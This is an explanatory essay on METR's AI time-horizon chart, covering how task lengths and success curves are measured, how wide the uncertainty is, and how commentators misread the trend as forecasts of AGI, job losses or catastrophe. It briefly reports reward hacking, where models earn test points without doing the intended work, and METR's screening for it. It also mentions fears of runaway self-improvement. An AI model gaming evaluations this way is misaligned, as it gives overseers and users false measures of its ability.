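# How measured AI capability trends get read as forecasts of impact

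## The steps between a test score and a forecast

An AI capability trend is a series of test results for successive AI models, plotted against the models' release dates. Researchers draw such trends to see how fast AI is improving. Investors, journalists and officials also use them to judge how AI will affect jobs, economic growth and human safety. The best-known example is the time-horizon chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR rates each model by the length of the software tasks the model can complete. Here, *capability* means what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that, and *impact* means a change in the world outside the test, such as in output, jobs, prices, damage or deaths.

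On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, estimating that it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled human at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 test tasks were that long, and the estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Within a couple of days, alarmed posts had flooded Twitter, the AI critic Gary Marcus reported in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Other readers were delighted. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, James Pethokoukis (2026) discussed one enthusiast's claim that we are "taking off" and asked whether the result was a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a skilled human can.

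In November, people again read a measured trend as a forecast, this time with higher stakes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its headline figure, as given in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Within a week, the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* set out a naive extrapolation that reached full recursive self-improvement in perhaps less than a year. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and Zvi thought it would likely kill everyone if it came that quickly. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) cited the same acceleration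 to warn executives and governments about the future of office work.

METR's software test measures programming ability, not effects on jobs or deaths. A reader who goes from a result of 16 hours of programming to a forecast about the labour market or extinction makes several inferences, and each needs an assumption that the test does not supply.

### Benchmarks and the organisations behind them

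A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. For years benchmarks were the usual evidence of AI progress, but they made poor trend lines. Models improved until they solved nearly all the tasks and the benchmark could no longer separate strong models from one another, which researchers call *saturation*. Somebody then wrote a harder benchmark, and nobody knew how a score of 40% on the new one related to 95% on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that a person who studied speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores of 2015, but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. High scores were also a bad guide to usefulness. By 2018 language models beat humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless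 for most tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon chart, also argues that benchmark designers often choose tasks because current models fail at them, which biases any comparison with people. It adds that no existing test could place GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as the reasoning models of 2024.

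METR used human working time as the common unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, while that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, was about 50 minutes, or 1,500 times as long. Between the two models, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

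The chart METR announced in March 2025 spread partly because its unit, an hour of work, is familiar to everyone, while hardly anybody knows what 70% on a given exam implies. The points also fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which surprised even METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR's tweet spread widely, and the chart later reached the Financial Times, as Marcus noted in *The latest AI scaling graph*. But the familiar unit is easy to misread. A "16-hour horizon" describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a machine works alone, and models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

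METR has about 30 staff and split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. It is funded mainly by private philanthropy; the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks results on many benchmarks and combines them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps its own version of this index, which is the source of the 1.9-fold figure. The AI Futures Project makes forecasts, including the scenario "AI 2027". It has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin disputes this in *Against the METR graph*.

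### Six steps from scores to consequences

The route from METR's test to a claim about the economy or about human survival has six steps:

1. Scores on tasks. A model attempts METR's tasks, and METR records which ones it completes.
2. A scale. METR converts that record into a number of human hours.
3. A fitted trend. METR draws a line through the numbers of the leading models, by release date.
4. An extended trend. Somebody continues the line beyond the last measurement.
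5. Success at real work. Somebody takes the hours on the line to hold for tasks outside the test.
6. Economic effects or harm. Somebody converts the work that AI could do into growth, unemployment or catastrophe.

Even raw scores rest on the assumption that the model solved the intended task. Models sometimes earn points without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR runs each task six times and has people review suspicious runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

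The scale assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and that every tenfold increase in time represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the second assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it fails between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two jumps look equally long on the chart.

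Fitting a trend adds the assumption that the slope reflects the models and would have been much the same with other tasks. This assumption holds up fairly well, though less so since 2023. When METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The slope is more reliable than any single model's horizon, which a systematic error in those human times could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

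Anyone who extends the line assumes that whatever produced the growth will continue at the same strength. Small disagreements about the slope then become large disagreements about dates. Going from 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes seven doublings. A projection that starts from 16 hours in May 2026 reaches 2,000 hours around the middle of 2030 at seven months per doubling, and in late 2028 at 131 days per doubling. The wide confidence interval around Mythos Preview matters somewhat less. At the slower rate, it moves the date about six months later or a year earlier.

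The step from test scores to real work assumes that the test tasks resemble people's jobs. METR says its time-horizon tasks do not resemble them closely. The tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, tries to narrow this gap with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, while gains on tasks with checkable answers continued exponentially.

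The last step, from capability to impact, depends on assumptions about people and institutions more than about models. A boom requires that firms hand work over to AI and that nothing else holds production back. Pethokoukis doubted the first condition even while reporting the May record, because companies were not yet sure they trusted the systems. A catastrophe requires that someone misuses the capability or that control over the systems fails, and that defences fail as well. The chart doesn't show whether any of these conditions will hold, and the METR researchers who make it differ in their own forecasts. When a reporter asked them in spring 2026 how likely it was that a runaway "intelligence explosion" would begin that year, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

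### Projection, forecast and prophecy

Statements about the future of the chart come in three kinds, which newspapers and research papers alike tend to call "predictions".

A *projection* is a conditional statement that a trend will reach a given value on a given date if it continues. An example is "If the 50% time horizon keeps doubling every seven months from 16 hours in May 2026, it will reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030." Anyone can check the arithmetic today, but the projection includes no claim about whether the trend will continue.

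A *forecast* is a dated claim with a probability and a stated way to check it. An example is "There is a 60% chance that METR will publish a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours or more for some public model by 31 December 2030." (The 60% is only an illustration.) The forecaster has taken a position on the trend that readers can check on METR's website. One miss does not refute a 60% forecast, but a long series of forecasts gives the forecaster a track record.

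A *prophecy* is a claim about what will happen, made without stating any conditions or any observation that would count against it. One example is "The METR chart is going vertical, and the end of human work is coming." No measurement in 2027 or 2030 could prove this wrong, because "coming" has no date. Both optimistic and pessimistic claims can be prophecies. "The METR chart is a toy, and AI will never do real work" also includes no test that would count against it in any given year. The philosopher Karl Popper made a related distinction between conditional predictions and unconditional prophecies.

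A projection becomes an unconditional forecast when people repeat it without its conditions. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that, if their results generalise to real software work, within five years AI will be able to automate many software tasks that take a human a month. According to Second Thoughts, many readers took the paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, which leaves out both the condition and the restriction to software.

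### Why a weak step does not mean a small impact

If a reader gives each of the five inferences between the scores and the consequences an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The remaining 67% is the chance that at least one inference fails, not the chance that little will happen. When an inference fails, the argument no longer supports its forecast, but the actual impact can be larger or smaller than the forecast. Growth can be faster or slower than the fitted line, and harm can come from an ability that the test never covered.

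Errors in the human times behind the scale can bias the horizons in either direction. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long experts need, because its contractors lack the background that a regular employee has on each task, and this would make the horizons too long. But METR also leaves out the attempts in which humans failed, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

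Forecasts that extend a trend have also been too low. Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher at METR, made a forecast in January 2026 that looked too cautious within weeks. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

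Current evidence from real work supports the sceptics about how capable agents are now and the extrapolators about whether they are improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI measured on its own research work, and found the extrapolated figure 33 times too high at 80% success. But in the same OpenAI data, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The March figure alone would therefore have been a poor basis for forecasting that agents would stay marginal.

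Evidence about impact itself can also go out of date quickly. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers worked with and without AI tools. The developers believed the tools made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower with them. Sceptics treated this as proof that the coding revolution was mostly hype. By early 2026 METR's follow-up put the effect at a speedup of roughly 20%. The original trial showed that developers had misjudged how the tools affected their speed, but it did not establish that the effect would stay small.

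## How a time horizon is measured and how precise it is

METR's chart of March 2025 was based on its first test suite, which had 170 tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. One of the shortest is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics processor so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. RE-Bench, a second collection, added seven machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

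The other 66 tasks take people between one and 30 seconds. METR needed them because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so HCAST alone could not have measured these early models. Each task imitates a single step in a programmer's work, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues finished writing the tasks before seeing how any AI performed on them.

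### Timing people

METR pays professionals to do the longer tasks and records how long they take. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. They get the same instructions and computing environment as the AI, and they earn bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR records their screens and audio, and discards attempts that used forbidden AI tools. For the very short tasks, the times come from METR's own employees.

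In its first study, METR collected 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. For each HCAST task, METR averages the successful times and drops the failures, reasoning that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. The alternative is to treat a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours.

METR averages the human times using the geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. One very slow person therefore raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that using the ordinary mean would raise the human times by about 25%.

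Some tasks have no measured time. METR counts the RE-Bench problems as eight hours by design, and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no successful timed attempt, so researchers estimated a time from looser trial runs and from similar tasks.

### Running the AI and fitting the curve

METR tests the AI as an *agent*, meaning a model together with software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue. METR first adjusts this software on a separate, smaller set of tasks to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent on every task, about eight times in the first study and six now. Each run is scored as a pass or a fail, and partial progress on a hard research problem usually counts as a fail.

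Before calculating a time horizon, METR screens the runs for reward hacking, using language models, keyword searches and manual review, and corrects the scores. It also checks that the agent did not simply run out of tokens. METR estimates that a full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

The passes and fails go into a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

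*p* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit the model's passes and fails. Some tasks are near-copies of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives tasks from large families less weight.

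Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of five hours and a β of 0.6. A ten-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. A 2.5-hour task is one doubling shorter, so the chance is about 65%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the expression inside σ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings. The model's 80% horizon is therefore five hours halved 2.3 times, or about one hour.

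A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, many of which the model consistently passes or consistently fails. METR's notes give the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most tasks near the horizon, running the model again would not change the result.

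In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, it was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. As Fithian points out, METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method does not itself produce exponential growth. If progress had been erratic, the points would have been scattered.

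### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

For some work, a system that succeeds half the time is close to useless, and even 80% is too low. Readers may therefore want to know the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. In the formula, a 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6. For the invented model with the five-hour horizon, the task then has to be 7.7 doublings shorter than five hours, or about a minute and a half.

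This number depends much more on the shape of the curve than on any observation. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different shape, based on a model in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured by how long a human would take. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), which halves with every additional *h* hours. If both curves have the same 50% horizon of five hours, Ord's gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 37 minutes and a 99% horizon of a little over four minutes. That 99% horizon is nearly three times as long as the logistic curve's.

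Ord's model is appealing because it has a simple explanation, which is that longer tasks offer more opportunities to go wrong. It predicts that every AI model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's fitted values show a larger gap. In the first study, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which is almost eleven times as long.

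The repeated runs also suggest that chance mistakes are only part of the explanation. If the runs were independent and the logistic curve gave the right odds for each task, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all fails. Fithian found that 83% were. Each model seems to have particular tasks it can do, and human time predicts only roughly which ones. A constant failure rate may still describe what happens within some tasks, but it is too simple to describe the whole suite.

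The 80% figures are not independent measurements. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. If a new model improves on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model got no worse at short tasks. METR's researchers would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to support one.

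METR has far too few tasks to measure a time horizon at 99% reliability. In the note, the METR researcher estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. A simple probability calculation gives a similar number. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect record on 300 tasks only just shows that the failure rate is below 1%. METR's whole suite has had fewer than 300 tasks, spread over lengths from seconds to more than a day.

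Mistakes in the tasks would also distort a measured 99% horizon. Suppose 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key or are impossible as written. This would barely affect the 50% horizon, but no model could score above 98%, so METR would calculate a 99% horizon of zero for every model, however capable. METR expects that the true 99% horizon is growing at about the same rate as the others, because the 50% and 80% horizons have had almost identical doubling times (212 and 213 days in the first study). That is a reasonable guess about the rate, but somebody deciding whether to rely on a system would need to know how long the horizon is.

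### How wide the error bars are

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a resampling method called the bootstrap. A computer randomly draws task families, then tasks within them, then runs, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. If a horizon depends heavily on a few tasks, it will change a lot depending on whether those tasks are drawn, and the interval will be wide.

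For most earlier models, the confidence interval extended about a factor of two in each direction from the estimate. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on limitations, a METR researcher wrote that they had no idea whether the model's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

Part of the reason is that the first suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, pointed out that one or two more successes on these tasks would raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of them were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which test skills the AI companies were deliberately training.

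The other reason is that METR can only find a model's limit if the suite contains tasks beyond it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from roughly 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is five and a half times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it. With so few failures on long tasks, METR could rule out a weak model much better than a very strong one. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the measurement was extremely noisy.

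When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. From then on, readers could tell from a point at the top of the chart that a model was beyond the reliable range, but they could tell little about how far beyond.

Differences between models are somewhat more certain than the intervals suggest. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every model's measured horizon would be too long, and the error would partly cancel in a comparison between two models. Even so, a METR researcher sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous record.

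METR calculates its intervals as if each task's human time were known exactly, although that time often rests on a few attempts. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. The increase was modest because most of the uncertainty already comes from the small number of tasks. A consistent bias in the human times would be more serious, because resampling the same biased times cannot reveal it.

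### Three versions of the test

METR has changed the suite twice, each time because the best models were running out of tasks to fail.

| Version | Tasks | Reported doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks, 21 with estimated human times | 212 days since 2019 (about 7 months) |
| January 2026 (version 1.1) | 228 tasks, 29% with human times set by experts' judgement | 196 days since 2019; 131 days since 2023 |
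| November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added, with estimated human times | About 3.6 months |

Version 1.1 mainly added long tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also moved the test to a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute and recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. It left out the others because companies had withdrawn them, they would not run on the new framework without major changes, or they had been far behind the best models of their time. METR reported that the new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals.

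On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from taking extreme values when data are scarce. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours, but by April the estimate was about 12. Anyone comparing horizons from different dates should therefore check that they come from the same version of the analysis.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated a month after its introduction. Kinniment and colleagues published an update on 20 November 2026. By then, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

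The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is better compared with the 131 days, or 4.3 months, that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023. The difference is an acceleration of about a fifth. Comparing it with the seven months of March 2025 would suggest that progress has become twice as fast, but that figure covers the whole period since 2019, including the slow early years. The 4.3-month figure is also why news reports in November said that the "original" chart had shown a doubling every four months.

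Even this smaller change should be interpreted cautiously. Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of 104 days, or about three and a half months, using only models from 2024, but they considered it too dependent on a few points to extrapolate. More models now support the fast rate, so it is harder to dismiss as a fluke. But it also depends on new tasks. METR's confidence in the older trend comes mainly from the enormous range of task lengths it covers, which helps less over a short period.

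### Which errors change the trend

Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, mainly because the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

The second criticism is partly right. The times for the 66 shortest tasks did come from METR's employees. Outside contractors did the longer tasks, but typically only about four people attempted each, and they were not typical programmers. Times can vary greatly depending on who does the task. When METR tried its method on real problems from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times could therefore be between about half an hour and two hours based on maintainers' times.

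METR replies that such errors move the trend line up or down but barely change its slope. If every human time is five times too long, every model's horizon is also five times too long, so all the points move up the chart by the same distance and the time between doublings stays the same. METR's researcher says the project was designed to estimate this rate of doubling, and that the exact horizon of any one model was never the important number.

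An error in a single model's horizon has little effect on the doubling time measured over the whole period. A rough calculation can use just two models, GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds in February 2019, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is an increase of about 21,600 times, or 14.4 doublings in 84 months, which makes 5.8 months per doubling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range. The doubling time is 6.4 months at the low end and 5.0 months at the high end, a difference of only about a month and a half.

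The same calculation gives a less certain result for the recent trend. Starting from GPT-4, which had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023, the 12-hour figure implies a doubling time of 4.7 months. A 5-hour horizon would imply 5.6 months, and a 66-hour horizon 3.5 months. METR fits its trend line to many models, so the line depends less on the latest one. But the newest models are all tested on the same few long tasks, and if those tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, adding more models will not correct the error.

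METR's reply also doesn't cover errors that grow with the length of the task. If the estimated times are right for short tasks but twice what they should be for long ones, the time horizons of recent models are overstated and those of early models are not, which makes the trend line too steep. Over the whole period since 2019, this adds only one false doubling to about 14. The effect would be much larger over a single year. At 3.6 months per doubling, a year contains 3.3 doublings, and if one of them came from overestimated task lengths, the true doubling time would be a little over five months.

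Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software problems for which people had estimated how long a human would take. Among models from 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. They concluded that the estimates for the easiest problems were probably too low, which would have made the weaker models' horizons too short and progress look faster than it was. Because the human times don't affect the models' answers, errors in the estimates alone could have shortened the measured doubling time by about a third.

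METR's long tasks are the most exposed to this problem. About one task in eight in the first suite had an estimated human time rather than a measured one, and 29% did in version 1.1. Most of the longer tasks have no measured time, and METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that a consistent error in their estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The tasks added in November 2026 also have estimated times. METR uses estimates because few experts will spend weeks on a test problem, and it would need several of them for each task.

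The bias could also run the other way if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for the long tasks would then be shorter than if the people who timed the easy tasks had done them. This would make the best models' horizons too low, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

METR's long-run trend combines very short tasks with longer ones that were timed differently. The times for the very short tasks left out the time a person needs to get acquainted with a problem, which could have changed the slope of the whole trend. To check this, Kwa and colleagues dropped the short tasks and used only models since 2023. They found a doubling time of 191 days, compared with 212 for the full data. This is good evidence that combining the short and long tasks did not create the trend, though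 the shorter series has wide error bars.

METR and Witkin largely agree on how realistic the tasks are. Mistakes in METR's tasks are rarely penalized, the resources an agent can use are seldom limited, and the agent never has to deal with another agent. They disagree about how much one can infer from the results about ordinary work. METR's reply does not address a related worry about the slope. AI companies train their models on problems that a program can check, and METR's tasks are also of this kind. If companies produce more and more such training material, scores on the suite could rise faster than general ability, and the gap would widen with every new model. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which stops companies from training on the exact problems but not on similar ones. Its researcher concedes that, to avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to write more realistic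 exercises than the AI companies do, and that this is hard.

Measuring longer tasks adds another uncertainty, even if every human time is correct. Up to about 30 hours, a tenfold increase in human time goes with a fairly regular increase in difficulty for AI, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian sees no reason to expect this to continue for longer tasks. If a 100-hour task turns out to be hardly more difficult for a model than a 30-hour one, horizons will rise sharply as soon as models reach that range, without a matching jump in capability. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the trend line will bend downwards even though the models keep improving as fast as before.

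## What commentators have taken the time-horizon chart to show

Kwa and colleagues made their projection conditional on their results holding for real software work, but both versions of METR's own summary left that condition out. On the forum LessWrong, METR wrote in March 2025 that extending the trend "predicts" that in under five years AI agents will be able to complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The version on METR's website, as Witkin quotes it, said "under a decade" instead.

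### From a software test to a forecast about everything

Within weeks, in spring 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the technical paper for stating its scope carefully. But they complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped the qualifications, and that other people on Twitter had made even stronger claims. One tweet they quoted predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest cognitive tasks" longer than an hour.

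In the week of METR's announcement, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that the graph, projected forward, "appears to get us to 'AGI' by 2028". He also gave good reasons for doubt, for example that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, might stop working well on longer tasks. But he ended by advising readers not to bet against straight lines on a graph, which is easier to remember than his doubts. A later post by the account @AISafetyMemes expressed no doubts and urged people to show the chart to anyone suffering from "Exponential Slope Blindness". Orban (2025) shared the post in July as confirmation of a hypothesis about accelerating technology that he had published a few days earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* reported that the "capabilities" of leading language models were doubling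 every seven months, although METR had measured only the length of software tasks the models could complete.

On 5 February 2026, MIT Technology Review called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommended the article as "particularly nuanced". Thomas Kwa of METR doubted that any caveats would survive the hype. His colleague Sydney Von Arx told the magazine that people should not tie their lives to the graph, but she also bet that the trend would hold. These statements are compatible, since someone can expect models to keep completing longer software tasks and still think the trend is a poor basis for choosing a career.

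Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the day the article appeared. Four days later the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay that compared the moment to the arrival of COVID and cited METR's doubling times. According to VibeCodeHQ, the essay had tens of millions of impressions within 24 hours. METR had not yet measured Opus 4.6. When it did, on 20 February, the mood went from "feverish to panicked", in the words of a Sky News reporter in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

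METR's own staff added to the alarm. One researcher posted a note to old college friends saying he was very confident that life would become "totally insane and chaotic". Another, Joel Becker, told Sky News that METR was increasingly nervous about the measurements it was publishing, and that he had stopped paying into a pension. Newspaper readers got the measurement and the conclusion about retirement in the same article, but a time horizon contains no information about retirement. Anyone who draws that conclusion from it has added assumptions about what longer software tasks will lead to.

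The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in May followed the same pattern. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph because METR could no longer measure the model's limits. Marcus replied that METR had run out of tasks only at the 50% success level, and still had plenty of room to measure the model at 80%.

*How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted, described Wall Street studying the chart with "Talmudic intensity" in April 2026, and chief executives changing strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. Around May, Ian King of the investment publisher Banyan Hill told his readers that the chart shows how long an AI can work before it starts making mistakes, which he called AI's growing attention span. He wrote that if the trend continued far enough, software would take on projects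 that had occupied teams of highly trained people for years.

Philip Fox gave policymakers a more careful reading in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. He explained that the chart covers only software and that nobody should take any single estimate literally. He still advised that a busy policymaker who could follow only one indicator should arguably follow this one. He called the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI capabilities and risks, and warned that no government was prepared for the future the chart suggested.

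### Why this chart travels so well

The chart's familiar unit helps it spread, but even careful readers can get the unit wrong. Fox started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and projected that AI would manage a week's task by 2028, a month's by 2029 and a year's by 2031. With the horizon doubling every seven months, those dates fit only if a week means all 168 hours, including nights and weekends. METR counts working time, in which a month is 167 hours. In working hours, the same trend reaches a week's task in 2027, a month's in 2028 and a year's in 2030, each about a year earlier than Fox projected.

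@AISafetyMemes, The New York Times and the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, compared the chart's straight line to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular pace. Moore's law held for more than 50 years, so the comparison makes the METR trend sound as dependable. But the length of a task depends on who does it and on which tasks METR chooses, whereas engineers can count the components on a chip.

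METR also gives reporters regular news. Between March 2025 and May 2026, it added models to the chart on 15 separate dates, about once a month. Each time, reporters had one number to compare with the last record, and AI companies competed for the highest. But METR skips some models because it has too few staff to test them all, and in May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Other charts from the same research have none of these advantages. METR's paper also included a graph of success rates on the messier half of its longer tasks, where no model got above 30%. Witkin argues that this graph should have been the main result, since those tasks are closer to real work, and that the study would then have had much less influence. He is probably right about the influence. Thompson's general rule is that a measure becomes less precise as it spreads in popularity as a meme.

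### Five misreadings

In a January 2026 note, Kwa listed the mistakes he saw most often in readings of the time-horizon chart (METR, 2026). He stood by the paper's core results but thought many readers overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

**The horizon as running time.** King mistook hours of human work for hours of machine work when he wrote of an "attention span". AI agents usually need far less time than people for the same task, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent could run for a week and fail, or finish in one hour a task that takes a person ten. The New York Times made a similar mistake when it introduced the chart as a way to learn how long AI agents "could work before getting stuck", though the article otherwise warned against reading too much into the chart.

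According to METR, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems also doesn't count as completing a thousand-hour task. A long task in METR's sense is hard to divide into shorter ones, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

**Software as all work.** *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, used the faster growth of software horizons to estimate a median of three years until AGI, even though its author expected the growth to slow down again. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and use a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on those tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

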